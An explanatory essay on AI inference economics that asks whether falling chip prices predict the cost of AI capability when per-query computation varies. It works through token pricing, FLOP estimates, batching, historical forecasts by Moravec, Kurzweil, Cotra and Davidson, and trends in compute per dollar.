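# Do falling chip prices predict the cost of AI capability when each query needs a different amount of computation?

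## How an AI answer becomes computation and a bill

The cost of an AI system's answer depends on the price of computing and on how much computing the answer takes. Computing has become cheaper for decades because chips deliver more arithmetic per dollar. Forecasters often extend that trend to estimate when an AI ability, such as writing a working program, will become affordable. In modern AI systems, the amount of computing varies between requests, which makes this estimate harder than if every request took about the same amount. It is therefore unclear whether falling chip prices still predict what an ability will cost.

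Two customers can use the same model at the same price per token and get very different bills. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's strongest generally available model. A token is the unit of text that language models process and companies bill for, about three quarters of an English word. Suppose one customer asks for the capital of Mongolia in 20 tokens and gets 30 tokens back. The bill is about a seventh of a cent. Another customer gives the model a day-long programming task, which uses 5 million input tokens of new material and 2 million output tokens. That bill is $120, almost 90,000 times as much.

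### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model is a network of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training and don't change when the model is used. Software splits the prompt into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers and sends these through the layers of the network. Each layer multiplies them by its parameters and adds up the products. The network then outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. It repeats this until the answer is complete, as imec's *What is your GPU* explains. Each run of the network is called a forward pass, and running a trained model to answer queries is called inference.

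Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). During a forward pass, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so the pass needs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, writes this as C ≈ 2PD, where C is the computation in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the same ratio for many common types of layer. The rule omits some of the computation for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. The omitted computation matters little for short texts but becomes significant for very long ones.

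Only active parameters count. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use a fraction of their parameters for any one token. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with public weights, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them per token, according to Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, a benchmark of AI chips. An answer of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, therefore takes

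2 × 37 billion × 1,000 = 7.4 × 10¹³ FLOP.

Turning this into dollars requires a chip, a price for an hour of its time, and a utilization, meaning the share of the chip's peak rate that real work achieves:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization) × price per second.

Nvidia's H100, a chip that many cloud companies rent out, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format. In mid-October 2026 it rented for $2.74 an hour, according to an index of actual transactions reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, derives a utilization of about 17% for a 70-billion-parameter model writing text on H100s. With these inputs, the answer occupies one chip for 0.44 seconds and costs $0.00033. A million such tokens would cost 33 cents.

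None of the three inputs is very solid. Using the median advertised rent from the same week, $3.53, raises the result to 43 cents. Rents also change over time. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026, so the same computation on the same chip became more expensive. The 17% is for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, and DeepSeek R1 is not a dense model.

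Real bills are higher. Patel and colleagues estimate that one company serving DeepSeek R1 spends up to $2.96 per million output tokens, about nine times the figure above. Much of the gap arises because chips spend so much time fetching data from memory. *How much AI inference can we do*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, shows how far off a calculation can be when it ignores this time. Dividing the peak rate of Nvidia's older A100 by the FLOP in one GPT-4 forward pass gives 560 passes per second, which the explainer says is much too high.

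### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two phases, which use a chip very differently. The model first reads the prompt, in a phase called prefill. All of the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip processes them in parallel and uses each parameter it fetches from memory for hundreds or thousands of tokens at once. The model then writes the answer, in a phase called decode. Each new token depends on the one before it, so an answer of 1,000 tokens normally takes 1,000 forward passes in a row.

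Under the 2-FLOP rule, a token requires the same amount of arithmetic in prefill and decode, but its cost differs between the two. Erdil expects utilization of 50% or more in prefill, compared with 17% in decode, and concludes that input tokens should sell for about a third of the price of output tokens. OpenAI's 2024 prices for GPT-4o had roughly that ratio, while the ratio for Claude Fable 5.2 is one to five.

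Writing one token at a time would take far more computation if the model had to reprocess the whole text at each step. Instead, the software saves each token's keys and values, which are intermediate results the attention step will need later, in the KV cache. The model then processes only the newest token at each step and looks up the saved results for earlier tokens.

The cache takes a lot of memory. Its size is

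2 × bytes per number × numbers per head × heads × layers × tokens,

where a head is one of the parallel units that carry out attention, and the 2 stands for one key and one value. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, works this out for LLaMA 2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023. A single text of 8,192 tokens needs 6.7 gigabytes of cache. The model's parameters take 26 gigabytes, so four such conversations fill as much memory as the model does. Later designs shrank the cache considerably. For DeepSeek R1, Patel and colleagues give about half a gigabyte for a text of the same length.

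A provider can also keep the cache between requests and charge less for text that the model has already processed. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for these cache reads, a fortieth of the normal input price. Suppose the day-long programming task takes 1,000 steps, and each step builds on 100,000 tokens of earlier work. The model then reads 100 million tokens from the cache, which adds $20 to the bill instead of the $800 it would add at the full input price.

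Long texts still cost more to serve, because the model must read the entire cache to generate each new token. Some prices reflect this. In Anthropic's *Claude Platform* price list, one set of per-token rates rises fivefold once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens. A flat per-token price is an average over short requests that cost the provider less and long ones that cost more.

### Batching and the price of speed

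At each decoding step, the chip has to read every parameter it will use from memory. A dense model with 8 billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes. An H100 reads about 3.3 terabytes per second, so reading all the parameters once takes 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds, so a chip serving a single user would do arithmetic for well under 1% of the time.

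Providers get around this by batching: the chip computes the next token for many users in the same pass, and one read of the parameters serves them all. In the simplest case, with a dense model on one chip and short texts, Erdil gives the chip time per token as whichever is larger of

(p × N) ÷ (b × B)  and  (2 × N) ÷ C.

N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, b the batch size, B the memory bandwidth in bytes per second and C the peak rate in FLOP/s. The left-hand term is the time for reading parameters, which shrinks as the batch grows, while the right-hand term is the time for arithmetic, which stays the same. They are equal when b = p × C ÷ (2 × B), or about 300 users for the H100 above. A larger batch slows everyone down and saves nothing. How To Scale Your Model gives a figure of 240 for Google's TPU v5e chip and notes that so many simultaneous requests are hard to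 achieve outside bulk work. Each user also needs a separate KV cache, which batching cannot share, so the savings shrink as the caches fill the memory.

The textbook calculates what users give up in exchange. Its figures are for a 13-billion-parameter model with a reduced KV cache on eight TPU v5e chips, and they are theoretical limits that real systems do not quite reach.

| Users in the batch | Time per step (ms) | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
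|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 240 | 240 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 179 | 1,429 |
| 16 | 7.2 | 138 | 2,212 |
| 32 | 10.5 | 95 | 3,048 |
| 64 | 17.0 | 59 | 3,757 |

The eight chips cost the same per hour in every row. Serving 64 users instead of one cuts the cost per token by a factor of almost 16, but each user's text appears at a quarter of the speed. In a benchmark by Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 on Nvidia's newer B200 chips costs about $0.56 per million output tokens when each user receives 50 tokens per second, and about $4 at 125 tokens per second. With the same model and hardware, making the output 2.5 times as fast therefore raises the cost per token about sevenfold. A cost per token means little without the speed at which each user receives the tokens.

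Providers sell the same model at different speeds and prices. Fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 is up to 2.5 times as fast as the standard service, at double the price. Anthropic charges half the standard rate for batch processing, which is meant for jobs that can wait. For Claude Mythos 5.1, the batch rates are $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, compared with standard rates of $10 and $50.

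### Training, inference, and who pays what

A developer has to train a model before anyone can use it. Training runs the network over a huge body of text and adjusts its parameters to improve its predictions. Each token needs a forward pass, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter, and a backward pass, which takes about 4 more per parameter to calculate how each one should change. In EleutherAI's notation, the total is about 6PD FLOP, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

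The developer pays for a training run once and for inference on every use. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token and inference takes 2, so inference overtakes training in total computation once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, this happens after 30 trillion. The more a model is used, the less its training adds to the cost of each answer. A $100 million training run adds $10 to every million tokens if the model processes 10 trillion over its lifetime, and $1 if it processes 100 trillion. The average cost of a token can therefore fall steeply without any change in hardware.

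Each model's training is paid for once, but a company that keeps building successors pays for training every year. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025. It estimates inference spending at about $2.7 billion, based on a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue.

The provider's cost also differs from the customer's price. In early 2026, the cloud company Crusoe charged $1.35 per million input tokens and $5.40 per million output tokens for DeepSeek R1. Patel and colleagues estimate that these tokens cost Crusoe $0.23 and $2.96, which would leave gross margins of 83% on input and 45% on output. They assume that Crusoe runs efficient software and that its chips are never idle, so the real margins are probably thinner.

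A price can fall for reasons other than cheaper hardware. Claude Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1 did, which could be due to cheaper chips, a model that needs less computation, or a smaller profit margin. We can't tell which from the list price alone, and company accounts help only a little. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and had $5.6 billion in computing costs. That is about $2.07 of revenue per dollar of computing, up from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025, even though H100 rents rose over that period. Wider margins on each answer could explain the increase, but so could sales growing rapidly while training costs grew more slowly.

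## The argument from chip prices to the cost of capability

Since at least the 1990s, forecasters have used the price of computing to predict when AI will become affordable. They estimate how much computation an AI would need, usually by comparison with the human brain, and extend the past trend in how much computation a dollar buys. The forecast is the year when the required computation becomes affordable.

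### Estimates of the computation an AI needs

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the computing power needed to match human behaviour by starting from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Robot vision programs of the kind Moravec built need about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching human behaviour as a whole would take 100 million MIPS, provided the programs are very efficient.

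Moravec then asked when that much computing would cost about $1,000, a price at which humanlike machines would make economic sense. The number of MIPS that $1,000 could buy had been rising since 1900, and at the pace of the late 1990s it would reach the required level in the 2020s.

Other figures in the same paper suggest that one number might not be enough. A robot needed about 1 MIPS to follow a white line and 10,000 to find objects in clutter. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the figure for the brain. Moravec counted this as support for the brain figure by assuming that a human brain plays chess at a thirtieth of its full efficiency. But no independent evidence establishes that fraction, and chess may need less computation than most of what people do.

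MIPS also measure speed, not the total computation a job takes. Programs could find objects in clutter on a 10-MIPS computer in an hour, and the same job would take under four seconds at 10,000 MIPS. Someone who wants a robot has to buy that speed, but a customer charged per answer is paying for the total computation.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil centred his argument on the price trend itself. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) called "computational speed per unit cost" the most appropriate measure to track and plotted it for 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. This measure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and other technologies to take over.

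*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to one of Kurzweil's books, estimates that simulating the brain would take 10¹⁶ calculations per second if the simulation reproduces what each region does, or about 10¹⁹ if it models every neuron in detail. The appendix projects that $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023, and that one cent will buy the same around 2037. The price falls by a factor of 100,000 in 14 years, or by half about every ten months. Since the computation required is the same in both years, cheaper hardware accounts for the entire fall. In Edge's *THE SINGULARITY*, Kurzweil described software as the more controversial part of the problem.

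Moravec's figure is about a hundredth of Kurzweil's, if one instruction counts as one calculation. If computing per dollar doubles every year, a hundredfold difference moves the forecast by less than seven years, so a forecaster who expected that trend could be badly wrong about the computation required and still get the decade roughly right. If computing per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, the same difference moves the forecast by almost 17 years.

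Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used the brain for a different purpose. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold, and Cotra wanted to know when someone could afford to train it. Open Philanthropy's *new report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, a companion study, draws the same contrast with Moravec and Kurzweil. The computation needed to run the model still matters in Cotra's calculation, because it determines the training bill:

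training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the computation the model uses per subjective second, which is the amount of thinking a person does in a second. H is the number of subjective seconds the model needs to experience before it is clear whether a change to its parameters helped. K × P^α is the number of stretches of H subjective seconds it takes to train a model with P parameters. Cotra estimated P from F, so a mistake about F affects the result both directly and through P.

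For F, Cotra used a probability distribution centred on 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times the central estimate for the brain. Cotra added the factor of ten based on a judgment about how sophisticated the network designs of 2020 were. The distribution represents uncertainty about the right number, not a model that uses 10¹⁴ FLOP for one second of thought and 10¹⁸ for the next. Cotra mentioned mixtures of experts, such as Google's GShard, as an exception, but estimated the parameter count from the ratio in more typical networks.

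Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) extended Cotra's work into a model of the economy. In this model, running an AI takes 10¹⁶ FLOP per second with 2020 algorithms, and less as software improves. In a fully automated economy, the number of AIs the world can run is proportional to the product of spending on running them, FLOP per dollar, and software quality. The cost of running one AI therefore falls as hardware gets cheaper and software improves. Davidson's starting assumption was that software quality doubles every 2.5 years.

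The full text of Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* contains the plainest version of the inference. An Nvidia A100 chip rented for $1 an hour and delivered about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If a human brain does 10¹⁵, ten such chips could do the same amount of computation for about $10 an hour. Davidson expected computing to keep getting cheaper, and concluded that once AI could do a task at all, it would do it for less than a human. This conclusion depends heavily on how much computation is needed to match the brain. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, the figure in Davidson's main model, it would take 100 chips costing $100 an hour, more than most people earn.

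Enough time has passed to partly check these forecasts. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* discusses a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who found that Cotra and Davidson had both underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute. Effective compute is the product of spending on training, FLOP per dollar and software quality, so an error in the total could come from any of the three.

### Five premises

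To get from a trend in chip prices to a trend in the cost of a capability, a forecaster has to assume five things:

1. Computation per dollar of hardware grows steadily.
2. The prices buyers pay follow the price of hardware.
3. Utilization is stable.
4. The computation a capability needs is fixed, or falls at a known rate.
5. A single number can represent that need for all inputs.

The hardware trend received less scrutiny than it deserved. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* says that Cotra expected FLOP per dollar to double every 2.5 years but spent relatively little time on that forecast. Davidson replaced the straight extrapolation with a model in which research spending drives progress in chips. AI Impacts' *recent trend in the cost of computing* reports that the trend had slowed from a tenfold gain every four years to one every 10 to 16 years. A thousandfold fall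 in price takes 12 years at the older rate and 30 to 48 at the newer one.

Even if chip prices fall steadily, users' bills may not. Moravec and Kurzweil imagined someone buying a computer outright, but most AI users today buy tokens from a company that may itself rent its chips, so chip prices, rents and token prices can move separately. Davidson acknowledged in a footnote that heavy demand for AI chips could push prices back up, but had not analysed by how much. According to SemiAnalysis, H100 contract rents rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, when a forecaster relying on the hardware trend would have expected them to fall.

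Forecasts often build utilization into another number, which makes it easy to overlook. The A100's peak rate is about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the 16-bit format. Davidson's 10¹⁴ therefore implies utilization of about a third of peak, and the $10 figure would change if utilization were different.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay by a self-described non-expert, suggests that utilization stays roughly level from year to year only because engineers work hard to keep it there. In its hypothetical example, a company uses 60% of its chips' peak rate. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilization drops to 40% until better software brings it back to 60%. Counting this recovery as a 1.5-fold software gain would count the same improvement twice in a forecast that already assumes the new chips run at 60% of their peak.

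The amount of computation a capability needs is harder to estimate. Moravec and Kurzweil treated it as fixed, while Davidson let it fall as software improved. Davidson also noted that it might not follow any fixed path, because developers can trade computation in training against computation in use. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Under the 2-FLOP rule, one attempt by the larger model takes 30 times as much computation as one attempt by the smaller model, while 100 attempts by the smaller model take 100 times as much, leaving aside the work of picking the best. The smaller model therefore uses more than three times as much computation per answer to reach the same score, but the larger model costs more to train.

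The choice between training a larger model and running a smaller one for longer affects when a capability becomes cheap. A company might reach the capability early by running a smaller model for a long time on each problem, and later train a larger model that needs far less time. The cost of an answer would then start very high and fall much faster than hardware prices. Davidson allowed for the possibility that the first AI able to do a valuable task would be very expensive to run.

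For predicting a trend, the assumption that every input needs the same amount of computation is the one of the five that a forecaster can most safely drop, although it looks like the weakest because modern systems plainly violate it. Davidson already listed the ability to use smaller models for easier tasks among AI's advantages over people, who have only one brain size for every task.

### The cost equation

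Let C be the average cost of computation per query for a system that reaches the required score. Then

C = p × E[F(x) ÷ u(x)].

Here p is the price in dollars of one FLOP at the chip's peak rate, F(x) is the number of FLOP the system spends on an input x, and u(x) is the chip's utilization while it processes x. E is the average over the input mix, weighted by how often each kind of query occurs. The equation is true by definition, so anyone who disputes a forecast must dispute one of these quantities.

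For a single query, this is the same calculation that gave $0.00033 for a 1,000-token answer from DeepSeek R1. The new step is averaging over many different queries.

Each premise concerns one part of this equation. A steady hardware trend and prices that follow it make p predictable. Stable utilization keeps u from drifting. A fixed or predictable need makes F predictable over time, and the single-number assumption removes the dependence on x.

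Each query's arithmetic should be divided by its own utilization before averaging, because hard queries may use a chip less efficiently than easy ones. Suppose 90% of queries take one unit of arithmetic at 50% utilization, and 10% take 50 units at 20%. The correct average is 0.9 × 1 ÷ 0.5 + 0.1 × 50 ÷ 0.2 = 26.8 units of peak capacity. Dividing the average arithmetic, 5.9 units, by the average utilization, 47%, gives only 12.6. This understates the cost by more than half, because most of the arithmetic runs at the lower utilization.

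Now write A for the average E[F(x) ÷ u(x)], so that C = p × A. Taking logarithms gives

log C = log p + log A,

and differentiating with respect to time gives

growth rate of C = growth rate of p + growth rate of A.

The rates here are instantaneous, so they add up, as *Takeoff speeds report* explains for a similar formula. For yearly changes, the fractions that remain have to be multiplied instead. If p falls by 30% in a year and A falls by 50%, the cost falls to 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 of its starting value, which is a drop of 65%, not the 80% that adding would give.

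If A stays constant, C falls at the same rate as p. This holds however much F varies between inputs, because the equation contains only the average. A system could use a million times as much computation on one question as on another, and its average cost would still halve whenever the price of computing halved. If A changes over time, C and p no longer fall at the same rate. A can change because users send harder queries, the system starts to use more or less computation on the same queries, or utilization changes.

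Forecasters can therefore use a single figure for computation per query, as long as it is the average and not the median. If nine queries in ten take one unit of computation and the tenth takes 50, the median is 1 and the average is 5.9. Someone who uses the median will underestimate the bill almost sixfold, but will still predict its trend correctly if the mix of queries doesn't change.

A customer who pays per token also pays the provider's markup, which multiplies C, so the markup's growth rate is another term in the sum. If a provider's computing costs halve while its markup doubles, its price stays the same.

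### Easy and hard queries

The effect of a changing mix can be surprisingly large. Take the same two groups of queries, 90% easy ones at one unit and 10% hard ones at 50, and assume for simplicity that utilization is the same for both. The average is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9 units.

If p starts at one dollar per unit, a query costs $5.90 on average. Halving p halves this to $2.95.

Suppose that over the same period the share of hard queries doubles to 20%. The average query then needs 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 10.8 units of computation, which costs $5.40 at the new price. Chips give twice as much computation per dollar, but the average cost per query falls by only 8%. If the change takes 2.5 years, the price of computation p falls at a rate of about 28% a year, the average computation per query A grows at 24%, and the average cost per query C falls at the difference, about 3.5%.

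If a share h of queries is hard, the average query takes 1 + 49h units. Raising h from 10% to 22% doubles that average and cancels the entire gain from cheaper hardware. The same would happen if h stayed at 10% but each hard query took 109 units instead of 50.

The average is so sensitive because hard queries, though only a tenth of the traffic, account for 5 of the 5.9 units of cost, or 85%. Making every easy query free would save 15%, while halving the computation for hard queries would save 42%. Anyone forecasting costs should therefore look mainly at the hard queries.

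Two buyers of the same system can use very different average amounts of computation per query and still see their costs fall at the same rate. If 1% of one company's queries are hard, it pays for an average of 1.49 units per query, while a company with 50% hard queries pays for 25.5, about 17 times as much. When the unit price p halves, both bills halve, provided neither company changes what it asks.

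Such a change is more likely in a company's bill than on a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, so the share of hard ones cannot rise, and its average cost changes only if systems start to handle the same questions differently. But once a company's employees find that a system can solve hard problems, they may well give it more of them, which raises the average cost per query even if every problem has become cheaper to solve. The company is then buying more capability than before, and a forecast for a fixed set of tasks does not cover that increase.

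### A lower level or a faster trend

Using less computation on easy queries saves a lot of money, but it doesn't by itself make costs fall faster in later years. Suppose an older system uses 50 units of computation on every query, because it has to be large enough for the hard ones and can't do less work on the rest. A new design uses one unit on each easy query. If 90% of queries are easy and the hard ones still take 50 units, the average drops from 50 to 5.9, a factor of 8.5.

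At Cotra's rate of one halving every 2.5 years, hardware alone would take 7.7 years to achieve the same reduction. With the new design, a query therefore reaches any given price 7.7 years sooner. This gain happens only once, and afterward the cost again halves every 2.5 years, as the table shows for a starting price of one dollar per unit.

| Year | Price per unit | Cost if every query takes 50 units | Cost if queries average 5.9 units | Cost if the system switches during the first 2.5 years |
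|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $50.00 | $5.90 | $50.00 |
| 2.5 | $0.50 | $25.00 | $2.95 | $2.95 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $12.50 | $1.48 | $1.48 |
| 7.5 | $0.125 | $6.25 | $0.74 | $0.74 |

Fitting a trend to recent prices in the last column gives a misleading forecast. Between year 0 and year 2.5, the cost falls from $50 to $2.95, which looks like a halving every seven months. At that rate, a query would cost about 17 cents in year 5. The actual cost is $1.48, more than eight times as much, because the switch cannot happen again.

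In this example, reducing the computation used for easy queries can improve on the old system by at most a factor of ten, because the hard queries would still contribute 5 units to the average even if the easy ones needed no computation. Any further gain requires using less computation on the hard queries.

Mixtures of experts are an example of a gain in the level of efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that they improve training efficiency by about a factor of two, or perhaps three for DeepSeek's highly optimized version. If hardware prices halve every 2.5 years, a factor of two is equivalent to 2.5 years of falling hardware prices.

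A long series of such gains could still add up to a trend, and Davidson assumes it will, since he assumes that software improves steadily. The essay doubts this for one large group of improvements, those that make a given model run more efficiently on given hardware, because they have limits. Chips can't exceed 100% utilization, and software can't store a number in less than one bit. Erdil estimates utilization at 17% for writing text, so perfect utilization would cut the cost by a factor of about six, after which utilization couldn't improve further.

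According to the essay, a more lasting source of savings is distillation, in which developers use a large model's output to train a smaller one. When the best large models improve, the small models distilled from them improve too, and reach scores that previously took a much bigger model. In the cost equation, F then keeps falling for the same score, and C falls faster than p as long as developers keep producing better large models.

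## What computing per dollar measures and how fast it improves

Most estimates of the annual growth in computing per dollar fall between 30% and 50%. Much of the spread arises because researchers measure different things. Buyers' prices do not always fall as chips improve. In 2026, the rent for AI chips rose while the chips kept improving.

The usual measure of computing per dollar is hardware price-performance, a chip's peak computing rate divided by its price. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 in 2025 at $26,000. The chip peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit format, so a dollar bought about 38 billion FLOP/s. If price-performance grows by 49% a year, the price of a FLOP (p in the cost equation) falls by 33% a year, because 1 ÷ 1.49 = 0.67.

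### Choices behind the number

Peak rates come from chipmakers' specifications. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, note that Nvidia's figures assume a boosted clock speed, which a chip can sustain only for a limited time before it gets too hot. The achieved rate is the peak multiplied by utilization. At Erdil's 17% utilization for writing text, a dollar's worth of H100 delivers about 6.5 billion FLOP/s, compared with a peak of 38 billion. Using peak rates overstates the level but gives the right trend as long as utilization holds steady. Utilization may change, and the resulting error in the trend can go in either direction. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

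The number format affects the trend more. A chip can usually do twice as many operations per second when each number has half as many bits. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang, is an extreme case. It describes a 1,000-fold gain in AI computing between 2016 and 2024, or 138% a year, but compares an old chip's 16-bit rate with a new chip's 4-bit rate. The new chip's rate is also doubled by assuming sparse data, in which at least two of every four numbers are zero. Without the factor of about four from the smaller format and the factor of two from sparsity, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year. Neither figure accounts for chip prices.

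On one set of Nvidia chips, Del Sozzo and colleagues found computing per dollar grew 41% a year in the 16-bit format and 31% in the 32-bit format. Counting sparsity raises the 16-bit figure to 50%. The chart in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses the 32-bit format, although AI developers mostly train models in smaller ones. A model that works as well with 4-bit numbers is cheaper to run, but formats can't get much smaller than that, and a forecaster must count the saving only once, as either better hardware or better software.

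Epoch AI tries to avoid the problem by multiplying each chip's peak rate by the number of bits in its number format, so that 1,000 operations on 16-bit numbers count the same as 2,000 on 8-bit numbers. This works less well for Nvidia's newest chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the B300 a rate of 14,000 trillion operations per second in a 4-bit format and 4,500 trillion in an 8-bit format. Multiplying by the bits gives scores of 56,000 and 36,000, so a buyer whose model needs 8 bits gets about a third less than the 4-bit score suggests.

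Most estimates use the purchase price of a chip, which is only part of the cost of computing. Spread over five years of continuous use, a $26,000 purchase price comes to $0.59 an hour, about a fifth of the $2.74 at which H100s rented in October 2026. The rest of the rent has to cover the server, electricity, cooling, financing, idle hours and the owner's profit. If the chip became a third cheaper and nothing else changed, the saving would justify cutting the rent by only about 7%. In practice, price-performance improves mainly because chips get faster, and a faster chip also spreads some of the other costs over more arithmetic.

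A measure of computing per dollar that uses the price of the chip alone, rather than of the whole system, would have left out the rise in server prices in early 2026. SemiAnalysis reported that contract prices for DDR5, the type of memory in many servers, were heading for about five times their level of a year earlier. Server makers then raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen. Nvidia and TSMC, which makes its chips, barely changed theirs, according to a later SemiAnalysis article.

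The best chip can deliver far more computing per dollar than most buyers get. Google's TPU v6e delivers 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, while the average dollar spent on AI chips in late 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹². Google did not sell the v6e to other companies, so its price-performance is a poor guide to what they could buy.

### What the average dollar bought from 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate covers 24 chips and weights them by spending. For each quarter, it divides the combined peak performance of all chips sold by the total spent on them:

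performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold).

A widely sold chip therefore counts for more than a rare one. By this measure, performance per dollar grew 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At 49% a year, it doubles every 1.7 years. The figure is in constant 2025 dollars; without adjusting for inflation, it is 45%. Epoch AI (2026) still gave 49% as its current estimate in November.

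Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled every year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on a GB200, an early Blackwell product, bought 1.76 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100. The ratio for the later GB300 was 2.33. The table averages Epoch AI's figures for individual chips for each quarter.

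| Quarter | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Share of spending on GB200 and GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Spring 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Late 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Spring 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Late 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Between the first and last quarters, performance per dollar grew by a factor of 2.5, or about 40% a year. Epoch AI's 49% comes from a smooth trend fitted to all 12 quarters, which is steeper because most of the gain came in a single jump. In the last quarter of 2025, with the switch to Blackwell mostly complete, the average improved by only about 2%.

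Three years of data with only one change of generation is weak evidence for a trend, and the 90% interval doesn't include uncertainty about the timing or size of the next jump. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 was at its launch in 2016. That is also an improvement of about 49% a year over nine years, which gives the shorter trend some support.

Epoch AI warns that these figures use peak performance, and that results on real workloads can differ considerably depending on software, networking and memory. It also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what the two companies paid their manufacturing partners, since neither sold its chips to outsiders in this period. Nvidia's prices include its large profit margin, so the comparison favors Google and Amazon. The effect on average performance per dollar is modest, because Google's TPU v6e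 and Amazon's Trainium2 accounted for only 5% of spending in late 2025 and 11% of performance. Doubling the price of both would lower the average by about 5%, or somewhat more if Google's other chips were repriced too.

### Longer trends

In 2022, Epoch AI used data on 470 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI runs on, to estimate that FLOP/s per dollar had doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. Cotra had assumed the same rate. The doubling time was 2.95 years for the top GPUs at each date and 2.07 years for the GPUs that AI researchers typically used.

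Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 data-center GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. They found that 16-bit computing per dollar doubled every two years, close to Epoch AI's figure for GPUs used in AI research. They think other estimates understate the improvement because they include chips that few AI companies use or leave out tensor cores, the parts of a chip that specialize in the matrix arithmetic of AI. However, they found no reliable launch price for about a third of the chips they studied, and list prices don't reflect the discounts that large buyers negotiate.

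| Estimate | Period | Growth in computing per dollar | Gain over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all GPUs | 2006–2021 | 32% a year | 16-fold |
| Epoch AI, GPUs in AI research | 2006–2021 | 40% a year | 28-fold |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 41% a year | 31-fold |
| Epoch AI, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 49% a year | 54-fold |

The estimates in the first and last rows cover different chips, so the gap between them doesn't establish a sharp acceleration. Almost half of the gap closes when both estimates cover chips that AI developers use. The remaining difference, between about 40% and 49% a year, is within Epoch AI's interval of 36% to 66%. That interval is wide enough to matter, because over a decade growth of 36% a year gives a 22-fold gain and growth of 66% gives almost 160-fold.

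The first premise, that computation per dollar grows steadily, therefore holds fairly well over a decade or more, although the rate is uncertain and the premise is a poor guide to any particular year.

### Memory improves more slowly than arithmetic

Price per FLOP reflects the cost of computing only when arithmetic is the bottleneck. When a model writes text, the bottleneck is often memory bandwidth, which has improved much more slowly. The table gives the rates of improvement that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for all the Nvidia data-center GPUs in their study.

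| Property | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth per dollar per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 62% | 1.4 years | 41% |
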